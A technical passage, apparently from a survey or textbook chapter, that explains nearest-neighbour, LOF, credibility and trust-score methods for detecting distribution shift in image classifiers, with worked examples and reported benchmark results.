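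Suppose x has similarity 0.90 to A, 0.85 to B and 0.80 to C. A and B are near-copies with similarity 0.98, and C has similarity 0.60 to each. B fails the test against A because 0.85/0.90 is about 0.94, which is below 0.98. C passes because 0.80/0.90 is about 0.89, which is above 0.60. The method therefore keeps C and drops B, although B is more similar to x. The final weights are 0.66 for A and 0.41 for C, with a remaining error of 0.08. The weights become 0.62 and 0.38 when rescaled to add up to 1.

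Each surviving neighbour sets up a boundary, and any example behind that boundary is redundant. Together the boundaries enclose a region around the input, and the surviving neighbours form the corners of a polytope, a many-sided solid. If the training data lie on only one side of the input, non-negative weights cannot fully rebuild it, and a larger error remains. Shekkizhar and Ortega suggest that this error could reveal dataset shift, but they did not test this.

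In a test using a network with about 97% accuracy on CIFAR-10, computer-generated images and adversarial ones, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake, had fewer surviving neighbours on average than real photographs. But a low count does not always mean that an input is isolated. An exact copy of a training image also has only one surviving neighbour, since every other example is redundant next to it. The remaining error distinguishes the two cases because it is zero for the copy and large for an isolated input.

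### How many examples carry the weight

Even after redundant neighbours are gone, one example may dominate the rest. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the *effective number of supporting examples* is

N_eff = 1 / Σ_i w_i².

N_eff is 10 for ten equal weights and 1 for a single weight of 1. For weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum of squares is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, so N_eff is about 1.9. The prediction is about as concentrated as if it depended on two examples, although four have non-zero weight. The NNK weights of 0.62 and 0.38 in the example above also give about 1.9. Contributions can be negative, and a monitor then has to take their absolute values before computing N_eff.

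N_eff depends heavily on which weights are used. In the toy case, the contributions to the new cat's score, rescaled to add up to 1, give an N_eff of about 40. NNK would discard 98 of the 99 identical ordinary cats and give the remaining one a weight of 0.81 and the hairless cat 0.19, so N_eff would fall to about 1.4. The first figure is closer to a count of photographs. The second is closer to a count of distinct kinds of cat, which is usually more informative for judging whether an input has broad support.

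N_eff doesn't measure how far an input is from its training examples. If an input is equally far from 50 training examples and each gets the same weight, N_eff is 50 whether that distance is small or large. A monitor that uses N_eff therefore also needs a distance or the NNK error.

### Choosing the representation

Which training examples count as an input's neighbours depends on the vectors being compared. Raw pixels are rarely a good choice for photographs, because moving a dog a few pixels to the left can change thousands of numbers without changing the correct label. The network's inner layers remove much of this variation. Early layers still contain a lot of detail about texture and lighting, and later layers increasingly reflect the classes.

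Distances to training examples are often measured in the last layer before the output, because the network computes its answer from that layer alone. For the same reason, these distances can largely duplicate confidence. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, trained a small network to detect breast cancer metastases in lymph node tissue from one Dutch hospital, then tested it on 34,904 image patches from another. For the patches it classified correctly, confidence and the mean distance to the 100 nearest training patches had a rank correlation of −0.85. Distance and confidence were much less correlated in ShiftGuard, which measured distance to the class centres.

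Misclassified patches lay farther from the training data than correctly classified ones. Their median distance to ten neighbours was 0.19, compared with 0.11 for correctly classified patches, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance. But the change of hospital hardly affected the distances of correctly classified patches. Their median distance to a single neighbour was 0.10 at both hospitals, and their median distance to 1,000 neighbours was 0.18 at the first and 0.19 at the second. The network was also nearly as accurate at the second hospital, so these distances would be more useful for finding errors than for detecting a change in the stream. The results come from a single network.

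Neighbour methods seem to benefit when a network's features come from broader training. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared networks of similar design and accuracy, some pretrained on a large general dataset before fine-tuning and others trained only on the target data. On the pretrained networks, detectors based on the geometry of the features, including nearest-neighbour distance, tended to do best. Confidence-based detectors came closer to the top on the networks trained only on the target data.

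Their own detector compares gradients instead of activations, as influence functions do. It stores one average gradient per class and flags an input when too little of the input's gradient lies in the span of those averages. Storing the averages takes far less memory than storing one vector per training example, but the detector can't identify individual neighbours.

*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) replaces activations with a list of contributions from each input feature. These contributions divide a prediction among the parts of the input, whereas representer values divide it among training examples. To isolate one feature, NObSP runs inputs through the network with all the other features set to a baseline value. An oblique projection then removes whatever the other features could also explain, so that overlapping effects aren't counted twice. A separate term covers interactions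 between features.

On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, searching for neighbours among these lists instead of raw activations raised the average share of same-class neighbours from 0.654 to 0.713. This should give better examples for explaining a prediction, but it may not help detect a shift, because a representation organised more tightly by class can leave out other changes in the input.

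Many systems normalise every feature vector to length 1, so the squared distance between two vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine. This stops long vectors from dominating the search but discards their length. For the scaled-up inputs αx in Hein and colleagues' theorem, the feature vector has the form αu + v once α is large enough, with u and v fixed. If u is not zero, the unnormalised vector keeps moving away from the training data as α grows, but the normalised vector approaches the direction of u, which may be close to the direction of many training examples.

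The reference set also affects the distances. In a second experiment, Pizzochero and Ratti measured how far new proteins lay from a sample of older sequences like those used to train ESM-2, a protein language model. As the sample grew from 500 to 10,000 sequences, the median distance to ten neighbours fell from 0.20 to 0.17. Adding examples can shorten these distances but not lengthen them, so an alarm threshold set with one reference set may not suit another. The scores also vary with the random choice of examples, even when the size is fixed.

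A million feature vectors of 2,048 numbers take up about 8 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. Retraining the network changes its features, so the operator must recompute the entire set. Adding recent inputs keeps the set up to date, but it can also hide a shift, because once the set contains enough frames from a new camera, later frames from that camera will have close neighbours.

### When training discards the shift

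A neighbour search misses any change that training has made the features insensitive to, as with the aeroplane whose feature vector could lie close to those of dogs. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, call this failure *domain-sensitivity collapse*. They study classifiers whose training images all come from one visual domain, such as tissue under a microscope or land seen by one satellite. In the tissue images, every class has the same microscopic texture, so the texture doesn't help identify the correct class.

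They illustrate the mechanism with a linear model. Let the input be x = y·a + s, where the label y is +1 or −1, a is a fixed direction and s is random variation unrelated to the label. The model computes features Ax and classifies them with a weight vector w, and training penalises large entries in both A and w. Any part of A that responds to directions perpendicular to a increases the penalty without improving the classification, so the best A drops it. (This requires the random variation along a to be unrelated to the variation across it. Otherwise the model could use one to cancel the other.)

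If a = (1, 0), for instance, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 50) get the same features. Neither a distance computed from those features nor the margin, which also depends on them, can detect the shift of 50 units.

Real networks come surprisingly close to this. With C classes, the class averages differ in at most C − 1 directions. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network with 2,048 features, on eight single-domain datasets and measured the *effective rank*, which is roughly the number of directions in which the feature vectors spread. For colon tissue with six training classes it was 5.2, and for food photographs with 67 classes it was 65.3. On six of the eight datasets, it was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. The exceptions were rocks, with five classes and an effective rank of 308, and household waste, with six classes and a rank of 79. Images within a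 class vary a great deal in both, so the network had to keep more directions. (A related measure, the participation ratio, is the formula for N_eff applied to the share of variance in each direction.)

The paper also includes a theorem about nearest-neighbour distances. Suppose normal and shifted inputs differ by ε within the main class directions, and the average squared length of the features outside those directions is at most τ². Then the distance scores of normal and shifted inputs differ by at most about ε + 4τ², measured as the smallest average change that would turn one set of scores into the other.

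The 4τ² in the bound appears to be a mistake. Suppose every normal input coincides with a training example, and every shifted input differs from a normal one only by a step of length τ outside the class directions. The scores then differ by τ, which exceeds 4τ² whenever τ is below 0.25. The first step of the paper's proof also gives a term proportional to τ. A corrected bound would still be small when τ is small, so the qualitative argument still holds.

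Some of the signal also remains after severe collapse. In 28 of 30 data splits across the six datasets where this occurred, shifted inputs had more of their features outside the class directions than normal inputs did. These differences are small compared with the spread between classes, so ordinary distance gives them little weight. Mahalanobis distance gives them more because it divides each direction by its usual spread when measuring how far an input lies from a class centre.

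The proposed remedy, *teacher-guided training*, adds a second task during training. The teacher is a frozen copy of DINOv2, which was trained on a wide variety of images. For each training image, Yang and colleagues take the teacher's feature vector and remove the directions in which the class averages differ. The remainder mostly describes texture, style and other variation within classes. A small extra module must predict this remainder from the classifier's features, so the classifier has to preserve that information. Neither the teacher nor the module is needed after training, and the method requires no examples of shifted data.

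The paper reports false alarms in the opposite way from FPR95. It sets the threshold to catch 95% of shifted inputs and gives the percentage of normal inputs flagged as well. These are the averages over the eight datasets, with lower values better:

| Score | New domain, ordinary training | New domain, guided training | New classes, ordinary training | New classes, guided training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
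| Maximum softmax probability | 51.3 | 42.2 | 73.0 | 66.7 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 35.0 | 22.7 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 25.6 | 13.9 | 70.1 | 59.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance in frozen DINOv2 features | 1.1 | – | 81.2 | – |

Guided training improved neighbour distance most when the inputs came from a different domain, and very little when they were new classes from the same domain. Classification accuracy rose on five datasets and barely changed on two, but it fell from 84.8% to 80.7% on yoga poses. When the classifier itself started as DINOv2, the benefit was much smaller, and false alarms from neighbour distance on new domains fell only from 31.9% to 30.0%. Supervised contrastive training, which pulls the features of each class together, made neighbour distance worse than ordinary training did, with a false alarm rate of 44.4%.

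Collapse doesn't explain all the differences between datasets. With DINOv2 fine-tuned in the ordinary way, neighbour distance had a false-alarm rate on new domains of 1.6% for colon tissue and 71.6% for rocks, although rocks had shown the least collapse in ResNet-50. The rock dataset has only about 1,250 training images, and ResNet-50 classified 67% of its test images correctly, so ResNet-50's features may have been poor. Comparing each dataset with and without guidance gives better evidence, and guidance raised the effective rank on seven of the eight datasets.

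The frozen encoder detected a change of domain far better than the repaired classifier, with 1.1% false alarms against 13.9%. An operator who can run a second network would benefit from searching for neighbours in its features. However, the test domains, which included handwritten digits, house numbers and chest X-rays, were very different from the training data. A change to a new microscope in the same laboratory would be much harder to detect.

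The frozen encoder was also worse than the classifier's own features at recognising new classes within the domain. For colon tissue, catching 95% of images of unfamiliar tissue types meant flagging every normal image too. The encoder's features separated tissue from other subjects almost perfectly but hardly distinguished one tissue type from another. A monitor that must detect both kinds of change may therefore need two reference sets, one using the classifier's features and one using a general encoder's.

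## Scoring the training neighbourhood

A neighbour search returns a list of training examples with their distances and labels, which a monitor has to reduce to a score. A monitor could instead use a second classifier trained to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but that classifier can make no errors in training and still classify inputs far from the training data as familiar.

*Local Support Learning* (Ben-Kish, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example. The familiar inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the unfamiliar training examples lie between 2 and 3. A classifier that accepts everything below 1.5 as familiar separates the two groups perfectly. But if inputs can range from −10 to 10, it also accepts everything from −10 to 0. The training loss cannot prevent this, because it averages errors over the training examples and none lie in that region.

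The alternative is to accept an input only if it lies within some distance r of a stored training example. Every accepted input is then close to the training data, whatever shape the data have. But the monitor has to store the examples, and it rejects ordinary inputs that fall into gaps between them.

Ben-Kish and colleagues compared the two approaches while studying how to teach a language model new tasks without damaging its old skills. They used a gate that switched on the newly trained weights only for inputs similar to the new training data. A gate based on distance to stored examples preserved nearly all of the old skills, while a small neural network trained as a gate preserved fewer.

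### Distance to the k-th neighbour

The distance to the single nearest example is a fragile score. If one aeroplane ended up among the dog photographs by mistake, every similar aeroplane would have a close neighbour. The distance to the k-th nearest example is small only if at least k examples lie close by.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, built a detector on this distance:

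1. Run every training example through the trained network, take its feature vector from the last layer before the output, and divide the vector by its length.
2. Do the same for the new input.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance from the new vector to each stored one, and sort the distances.
4. Use the k-th smallest distance as the suspicion score, and raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold set on normal data.

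Between vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.9 gives a distance of √(2 − 2 × 0.9), or about 0.45, and a cosine of 0.5 gives exactly 1. Vectors at right angles are about 1.41 apart. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses 1 minus the cosine instead of the distance, which ranks inputs in the same order. *Catalyst* (2026) averages the distances to all k neighbours, and Sun and colleagues found that averaging worked about as well as using only the k-th distance.

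Dividing each feature vector by its length lowered FPR95 by 61 percentage points in the ImageNet test. Without this step, almost every shifted image passed as normal. Normal images tended to have longer feature vectors than shifted images did, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. For example, two vectors of length 10 with a cosine of 0.9 are about 4.5 apart, while two vectors of length 2 with a cosine of 0.5 are only 2 apart.

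Sun and colleagues used validation data to select k from ten values between 1 and 5,000. They chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. These values are about 1%, 40% and 100% of the number of training images per class, so there is no obvious rule for choosing k for a new dataset.

The choice of k also determines how many training examples count as support for an input. If the training set contains two photographs of hairless cats, a new hairless cat may have a small distance with k = 2. With k = 50, its score depends mostly on how far away the other cats are.

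### The 2022 comparison with Mahalanobis distance

When Sun and colleagues wrote their paper, the leading distance-based detectors used Mahalanobis distance to the class centres. This works best if each class's features form a Gaussian cloud, roughly an ellipsoid that is densest in the middle. Sun and colleagues rejected this assumption using a statistical test on their networks' features.

In another example from Ben-Kish and colleagues, half of the training data lie between −3 and −2, and the other half between 2 and 3. The best-fitting single Gaussian is centred at 0, so it rates 0 as the most normal value, even though the nearest training example is 2 away. A neighbour search would find this distance.

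For the main experiment, Sun and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-1k. They then tested them on images of other categories from four collections: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (both scenes), and Textures. One network had ordinary training and another had supervised contrastive training. These are the average FPR95 values, with lower values better:

| Score | Ordinary training | Contrastive training |
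|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.670 | – |
| Energy | 0.584 | – |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.874 | 0.632 |
| Distance to the k-th neighbour | 0.547 | 0.385 |

Neighbour distance clearly beat Mahalanobis distance on both networks. It also did so on a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, where its four FPR95 values averaged 0.38, compared with 0.63 for Mahalanobis distance.

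Neighbour distance had a much less secure lead over energy. On the ordinarily trained network, the lead came entirely from Textures, where FPR95 was 0.109 for neighbour distance and 0.537 for energy. Energy did better on the other three collections and had the higher average AUROC, 0.862 against 0.844. The much lower figure of 0.385 came from a network trained with a different method, for which the paper gives no energy result.

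The results for Mahalanobis distance were uneven on smaller images too. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, neighbour distance had the better average FPR95 (0.292 against 0.379), but Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five shifted datasets, including house numbers (0.092 against 0.280). Mahalanobis distance also did better in Yang and colleagues' tests on single-domain data, and *Don't Collapse Your Features* favours a multi-scale version of it. The 2022 ranking therefore seems specific to particular networks and datasets.

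### Memory and search time

For ImageNet-1k, the stored feature vectors take up roughly 10 gigabytes. Searching them with a purpose-built library added 3.4 milliseconds per image to the 7.0 needed for a simple confidence score. Mahalanobis distance took longer than either method, at 28 to 36 milliseconds in total.

Sun and colleagues also tried keeping a random 1% of the training images and reducing k from 1,000 to 10. The extra search time became too small to measure, and average FPR95 rose only from 0.385 to 0.392. But a benchmark average can hide the loss of rare examples. If a training set contains two photographs of hairless cats, a random 1% sample omits both 98% of the time.

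A more careful way to thin the set is to store an example only if it lies farther than r from every example already stored. Ben-Kish and colleagues did this and still needed 5.67 gigabytes for their gates. Summarising the data with mixtures of a few dozen Gaussians took 13.8 megabytes and preserved the old skills about as well. A mixture with too few Gaussians can still accept inputs that fall in gaps in the training data.

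Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, point out that storing neighbours also requires the operator to maintain a search index whenever the reference set changes. Their method instead divides the examples of each class into clusters and stores only the smallest and largest value of each monitored quantity in a cluster. For each cluster of the predicted class, it counts how many of the input's values fall outside these ranges, and it uses the lowest count as the input's score.

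### Distances in many dimensions

Neighbour distance can serve as an estimate of how densely the training data fill a region. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) gives the standard formula,

density at x ≈ k / (n · c_d · r_k(x)^d),

where n is the number of stored examples, d is the number of dimensions, r_k(x) is the distance to the k-th neighbour, and c_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1. If k examples fit into a small ball around x, the density there is high.

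Sun and colleagues use this formula to justify their detector. They assume that shifted inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense regions of the training data. A threshold on r_k(x) then gives the same decisions as the best possible rule based on the estimated densities. Real shifts can violate this assumption, as with the robotic surgery frames whose features clustered near a familiar class.

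The power d in the formula also leads to a common objection to neighbour methods, which is that distances barely reflect density in high dimensions. If the training data are 1,000 times as dense in one region as in another, the distance to the k-th neighbour is about twice as large in the sparser region in 10 dimensions, but only 0.3% larger in 2,048 dimensions, a difference that noise could easily hide. Distances between random unit vectors also vary less as the dimension grows, and in 2,048 dimensions 95% of them lie between 1.38 and 1.44.

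Feature vectors, however, usually vary in far fewer directions than they have entries. For the colon tissue classifier of Yang and colleagues, the effective rank was about 5. If the data filled only five dimensions, a thousandfold difference in density would mean a fourfold difference in distance. For their food classifier, with an effective rank of about 65, the same difference in density would mean a difference in distance of about 11%.

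In *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) studied how accurately neighbour distances can identify the dense part of a dataset. They proved that if the data lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface, the error depends on the dimension of the surface and not on that of the surrounding space. This holds even if a limited share of the examples is scattered through the whole space. The length of the feature vector alone is therefore weak evidence of whether neighbour distances will be useful.

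### Distance relative to the local spacing

A single distance threshold is the same for all regions, although some classes are much more varied than others. A distance of 0.45 between an input and the training examples around it is alarming if those examples typically lie 0.1 apart, but ordinary if they typically lie 0.5 apart.

The *local outlier factor* (LOF) adjusts for this. Breunig and colleagues introduced it in 2000 to find outliers within a dataset, and Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2021), in *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis*, applied it to the features of image classifiers. The calculation has three steps:

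1. For each of the input's k neighbours, take the distance to that neighbour or the neighbour's distance to its own k-th neighbour, whichever is larger. This keeps very small distances from dominating the result.
2. Average these k values and take the inverse, which gives the local density around the input. Do the same for each neighbour.
3. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by that of the input.

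A LOF near 1 means that the input has about as much company as its neighbours do, and a larger value means that it has less. Here is the calculation for an input that lies 0.45 from all its neighbours:

| | Tight region | Loose region |
|---|---|---|
| Typical spacing of the neighbours | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Local density of the neighbours | 1/0.1 = 10 | 1/0.5 = 2 |
| Local density of the input | 1/0.45 ≈ 2.2 | 1/0.5 = 2 |
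| LOF | 4.5 | 1 |

Szyc and colleagues first compared LOF with Mahalanobis distance on artificial data. The normal data formed two Gaussian clusters with 1,000 training points each, and the outliers formed a third cluster. In 1,000 dimensions, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance, while LOF stayed above 0.8. The data met the Gaussian assumption perfectly, so Mahalanobis distance probably failed because its covariance matrix was poorly estimated. In 1,000 dimensions, that matrix has about 500,000 distinct entries, too many to estimate well from 1,000 points per cluster.

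On real images the advantage was smaller. For a CIFAR-10 network shown CIFAR-100 images, LOF raised AUROC from 0.905 to 0.924. A version that used cosine distance and searched only the network's predicted class reached 0.932. With ImageNet classes missing from the training set, ordinary LOF improved AUROC slightly on one network, from 0.937 to 0.942, and made no difference on another. The version limited to the predicted class did worse than Mahalanobis distance on both networks.

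Adjusting for local spacing can also make detection worse. When Sun and colleagues tested LOF on their contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network, its FPR95 was 0.401, compared with 0.111 for plain neighbour distance. One possible reason is that LOF gives a distant input a normal score if its nearest training examples are just as isolated. Suppose the few hairless cats in a training set lie 0.9 from each other and from everything else. An aeroplane that also lies 0.9 from them gets a LOF of about 1, although the region contains hardly any training data. LOF is therefore better at finding an input that stands apart from a dense class than at finding every input with little training data nearby.

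### Agreement among the neighbours' labels

Neither distance nor LOF uses the network's prediction. If a network labels an image "9" but most of the closest training images are 4s, the prediction is doubtful even if those images are all very close to it.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, turn this idea into a score called *credibility*. Their method finds the k nearest training examples in every layer of the network. For each possible label j, it counts how many of all these neighbours have a different label, which gives the *nonconformity* of j. It then compares this count with the nonconformity of images in a calibration set, each measured for its own correct label:

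p_j = share of calibration images whose nonconformity is at least as high.

The label with the highest p_j becomes the prediction, and that highest p_j is the credibility. Suppose a network has three layers and k is 75, the value Papernot and McDaniel used. Each input then has 225 neighbours. If 180 of them are 4s, the nonconformity of "4" is 45. If 60 of 750 calibration images have a nonconformity of 45 or more, the credibility is 60/750, or 0.08. The credibility is low even though 80% of the neighbours are 4s, because 92% of the calibration images have higher agreement among their neighbours.

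The method can give a different answer from the original network, but its accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the network's on three datasets. Early layers can have tens of thousands of activations, so an exact search for the nearest training examples would be slow. Papernot and McDaniel used *locality-sensitive hashing*, which sorts vectors into buckets so that similar ones tend to land together, and compares the input only with examples in the same buckets.

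They tested credibility on networks that read digits:

| Training data | Shifted images | Mean softmax confidence | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters in computer fonts | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Handwritten digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 0.33 | 0.18 |

Papernot and McDaniel take the lower values as evidence that credibility is the better measure. But the two columns are on different scales. Credibility is a rank among normal images, so some normal images must also have low values, and on house numbers the normal images were spread across the whole range. Softmax confidence was above 0.8 for most normal images, so an average confidence of 0.33 might separate shifted images from normal ones just as well. Comparing AUROC would be more informative than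 comparing averages.

Credibility also doesn't take into account how far away the neighbours are. An input far from all the training data still has 75 nearest neighbours in each layer, and they may all belong to one class. Using several layers offers some protection, because the neighbours in one layer may disagree with those in another. If the cat-and-dog app is shown an aeroplane, the neighbours in the last layer might all be dogs, but those in an early layer, where texture and colour matter more, would probably include both animals. Papernot and Frosst interpret such disagreement as a sign that the input is ambiguous in *How to know when machine learning does not know*. But unfamiliar inputs can cause it too, so an operator who sees only a low credibility cannot tell whether the input is ambiguous or unfamiliar.

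Looking at an input's nearest training images can help explain why a network misclassified it. Papernot and McDaniel examined a well-known mistake in which an ImageNet network labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten nearest training images in that class showed basketball players, often with a ball in a similar place. After they cropped out the ball, the answer changed to "racket", and the nearest images showed tennis players on green lawns. These neighbours suggest that the ball contributed to the first answer and the background to the second.

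A deliberate attacker can aim at the neighbour search itself, by altering an input until its inner representations resemble those of another class.

### The trust score

The *trust score* of Jiang, Kim and colleagues uses labels and distances together. It first removes the most isolated examples from each class, since these may be outliers or errors. The score is then

trust = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class.

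If a photograph lies 0.3 from the nearest training example of a dog and 0.6 from the nearest training example of a cat, the prediction "dog" gets a trust score of 2 and the prediction "cat" gets 0.5. A score below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one.

Like the margin, the trust score compares two classes and discards what they have in common. Distances of 0.03 and 0.06 give the same score, 2, as distances of 3 and 6, so the score does not show directly whether an input is close to the training data. However, the trust score is limited far from the data. Let d be the distance from the input to the nearest example of the predicted class, and g the distance from that example to the nearest other class. By the triangle inequality, the input is at most d + g from the nearest other class, so the trust score is at most 1 + g/d. If g is 1, the score cannot exceed 2 at d = 1 or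 1.01 at d = 100. The margin of a ReLU network, in contrast, usually grows without limit as the input moves away from the data. The trust score's advantage depends on vectors keeping their original lengths, because no distance can exceed 2 if the monitor first divides each vector by its length.

The experiments tested how well the trust score identifies mistakes on familiar data and did not test whether it detects shift. On five small benchmark datasets, with three kinds of classifier, low trust scores identified wrong answers more precisely than low confidence did. The benefit shrank as the classifier became more accurate. For image networks trained on handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, the trust score gave little or no improvement over confidence, and Jiang and colleagues describe the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative. Changing the layer that supplied the features made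 little difference.

Under certain assumptions about the classes and with enough data, a sufficiently high trust score provably means that the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier. Even the best classifier is often wrong about ambiguous inputs, so a high score does not guarantee a correct answer.

### Several conditions at once

Each of these scores can miss a problem that another would catch. An input can have close neighbours with mixed labels, or distant neighbours with identical ones. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, therefore require a prediction to pass four tests. They target new classes that closely resemble known ones, such as an unfamiliar bird that looks like a nighthawk.

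Each test produces a strength from 0 to 1. Here is an invented example for a bird that the network labels "nighthawk", with limits chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Condition | Measurement | Example | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Distance to the k-th neighbour within the predicted class | 0.30, with a limit of 0.60 for this class | 1 − 0.30/0.60 = 0.50 |
| Exclusivity | That distance divided by the same distance for the closest other class | 0.30/0.33 = 0.91, with a limit of 1 | 1 − 0.91 = 0.09 |
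| Local consistency | Share of nearest neighbours with the predicted label | 8 of 10, with a minimum of 0.5 | (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.60 |
| Separability | How much closer the predicted class's centre is than the next one | (0.50 − 0.40)/0.50 = 0.20, with a minimum of 0 | 0.20 |

The *local risk*, 0.91 here, is 1 minus the lowest strength. Averaging the strengths would give a risk of only 0.65, because the good agreement among the neighbours would partly offset the other species being almost as close. Chen and colleagues use the minimum to prevent this.

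They combine the local risk with a *residual risk*, which measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features. The final score is

risk = α · local risk + (1 − α) · residual risk.

A fixed rule sets α using only normal data. If the residual risk in the example is 0.3 and α is 0.8, the final risk is 0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.3, or about 0.79.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on bird species, aircraft variants and ImageNet classes, in each case with similar classes left out of training. All the methods used features from DINOv2. The main measure looks only at images of new classes to which the classifier gave a confidence of at least 0.9, and reports the share that the monitor still accepted. Every method in a column rejected the same share of normal images:

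| | Birds | Aircraft | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of normal images rejected | 0.411 | 0.698 | 0.238 |
| New-class images accepted by: | | | |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.261 | 0.326 | 0.847 |
| Energy | 0.333 | 0.466 | 0.441 |
| ViM, which combines the residual with the logits | 0.246 | 0.097 | 0.360 |
| Four conditions plus residual | 0.198 | 0.071 | 0.336 |

The combined method did best in all three columns, but at thresholds where the monitor rejected 41% of normal birds and 70% of normal aircraft, which few operators could tolerate. The measure also favours the method's strength. Across new-class images of every confidence level, plain softmax confidence accepted fewer birds than the combined method (9.7% against 11.6%), and ViM accepted fewer images in the other two tests.

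It is also unclear how much the neighbourhood contributed. On aircraft, the four conditions without the residual accepted 0.241 of the confident new-class images, better than softmax confidence but much worse than ViM. The residual alone accepted 0.070 on aircraft and 0.323 on ImageNet, marginally better than the full method, although Chen and colleagues report that the full method did better than the residual on aircraft across a range of other thresholds. The neighbourhood tests made a large difference only on birds, where the residual alone accepted 0.338. The main comparison also leaves out plain distance to the k-th neighbour, so it does not show whether four conditions work better than one.

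ImageNet may have been difficult for the neighbourhood tests because its 500 known classes overlapped heavily in the feature space. Because of this overlap, the rule for choosing α gave 80% of the weight to the residual. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate a new class from a known one if the two overlap completely in those features.

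## Which shifts each score can and cannot detect

A margin measures how far an input is from a class boundary, and a neighbour distance measures how far it is from the training data. A shift can change one without changing the other. With two features and a straight boundary, we can calculate exactly how a shift affects each.

Suppose each input has two features, x₁ and x₂. In training they are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correct label is A when x₁ is positive and B when it is negative, and the classifier has learned this boundary perfectly. Its logits are wx₁ for A and −wx₁ for B, where w is a positive constant, so its margin is 2w|x₁|. The maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit and the energy also depend only on |x₁| here and rank inputs in the same order, so the results for the margin apply to them.

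Give the classifier two monitors, each with a threshold that flags 5% of normal inputs:

- The margin monitor flags inputs with |x₁| below 0.063, which form a narrow strip along the boundary.
- The neighbour monitor flags inputs with a large distance to their k-th neighbour. In a very large training set, that distance depends only on how dense the training data are around the input, and the density falls steadily with the radius r = √(x₁² + x₂²). The probability that r exceeds t is exp(−t²/2), so 5% of normal inputs lie beyond t = √(2 ln 20), or about 2.45.

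With 10,000 training examples and k = 50, the distance to the 50th neighbour is about 0.10 at the centre and 0.45 at the alarm radius.

Here is what happens to the two monitors when the inputs change but the labelling rule stays the same:

| Change in the inputs | Flagged by margin | Flagged by neighbours | AUROC of margin | AUROC of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
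| Mean moves 4 along the boundary | 5% | 96% | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Mean moves 4 across the boundary | 0.002% | 96% | 0.005 | 0.99 |
| Spread triples | 1.7% | 72% | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Spread falls to a third | 15% | practically 0% | 0.80 | 0.10 |

### Moving the mean

Moving the inputs along the boundary changes x₂ but not x₁. Every margin stays the same, so no test on margins can detect this shift, however many inputs it uses. The neighbour monitor easily detects the shift when the centre moves by 4, because only 4.3% of the shifted inputs still fall within the alarm radius of 2.45. A shift of 1 raises the monitor's flag rate only from 5% to 13%, and a shift of 2 raises it to 42%.

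Moving the inputs across the boundary is worse for the margin monitor. The strip it flags now lies 4 standard deviations from the centre of the shifted data, and only about one input in 60,000 lands there. Almost every shifted input has a larger margin than a typical normal input, so the AUROC is close to zero instead of 0.5. The neighbour monitor gives the same result as before because the training data are spread equally in every direction.

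The neighbour monitor misses the shift along the boundary too if domain-sensitivity collapse has removed x₂ from the features.

### Changing the spread

When the standard deviation is multiplied by s, the neighbour monitor flags a share exp(−t²/2s²) = 0.05^(1/s²) of the inputs, so tripling the spread raises the share from 5% to 72%. The margin monitor flags fewer inputs than before because fewer lie close to the boundary.

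When the spread of the inputs shrinks to a third of its old value, the neighbour monitor flags about two inputs in a trillion (0.05⁹). The inputs have gathered where the training data are densest, so their neighbour distances are usually smaller than those of normal inputs. The AUROC of neighbour distance is s²/(1 + s²), where s is the new spread divided by the old. It is 0.9 when the spread triples and 0.1 when it falls to a third.

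The one-sided alarm misses the contraction because it responds only to large distances, and contraction makes distances small. A two-sided test on a batch detects it quickly. The average of r² is 2 in training, with a standard error of about 0.45 for 20 inputs. After the contraction the average is 0.22, about 4 standard errors too low. A two-sided test on the margin also detects inputs moving across the boundary, because their average margin becomes about five times as large. It can't detect a move along the boundary, which leaves the distribution of margins unchanged.

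### When the missed shifts cause errors

The classifier has made no mistakes so far, so none of these shifts has done harm. When the learned boundary has small errors, some of these shifts cause mistakes.

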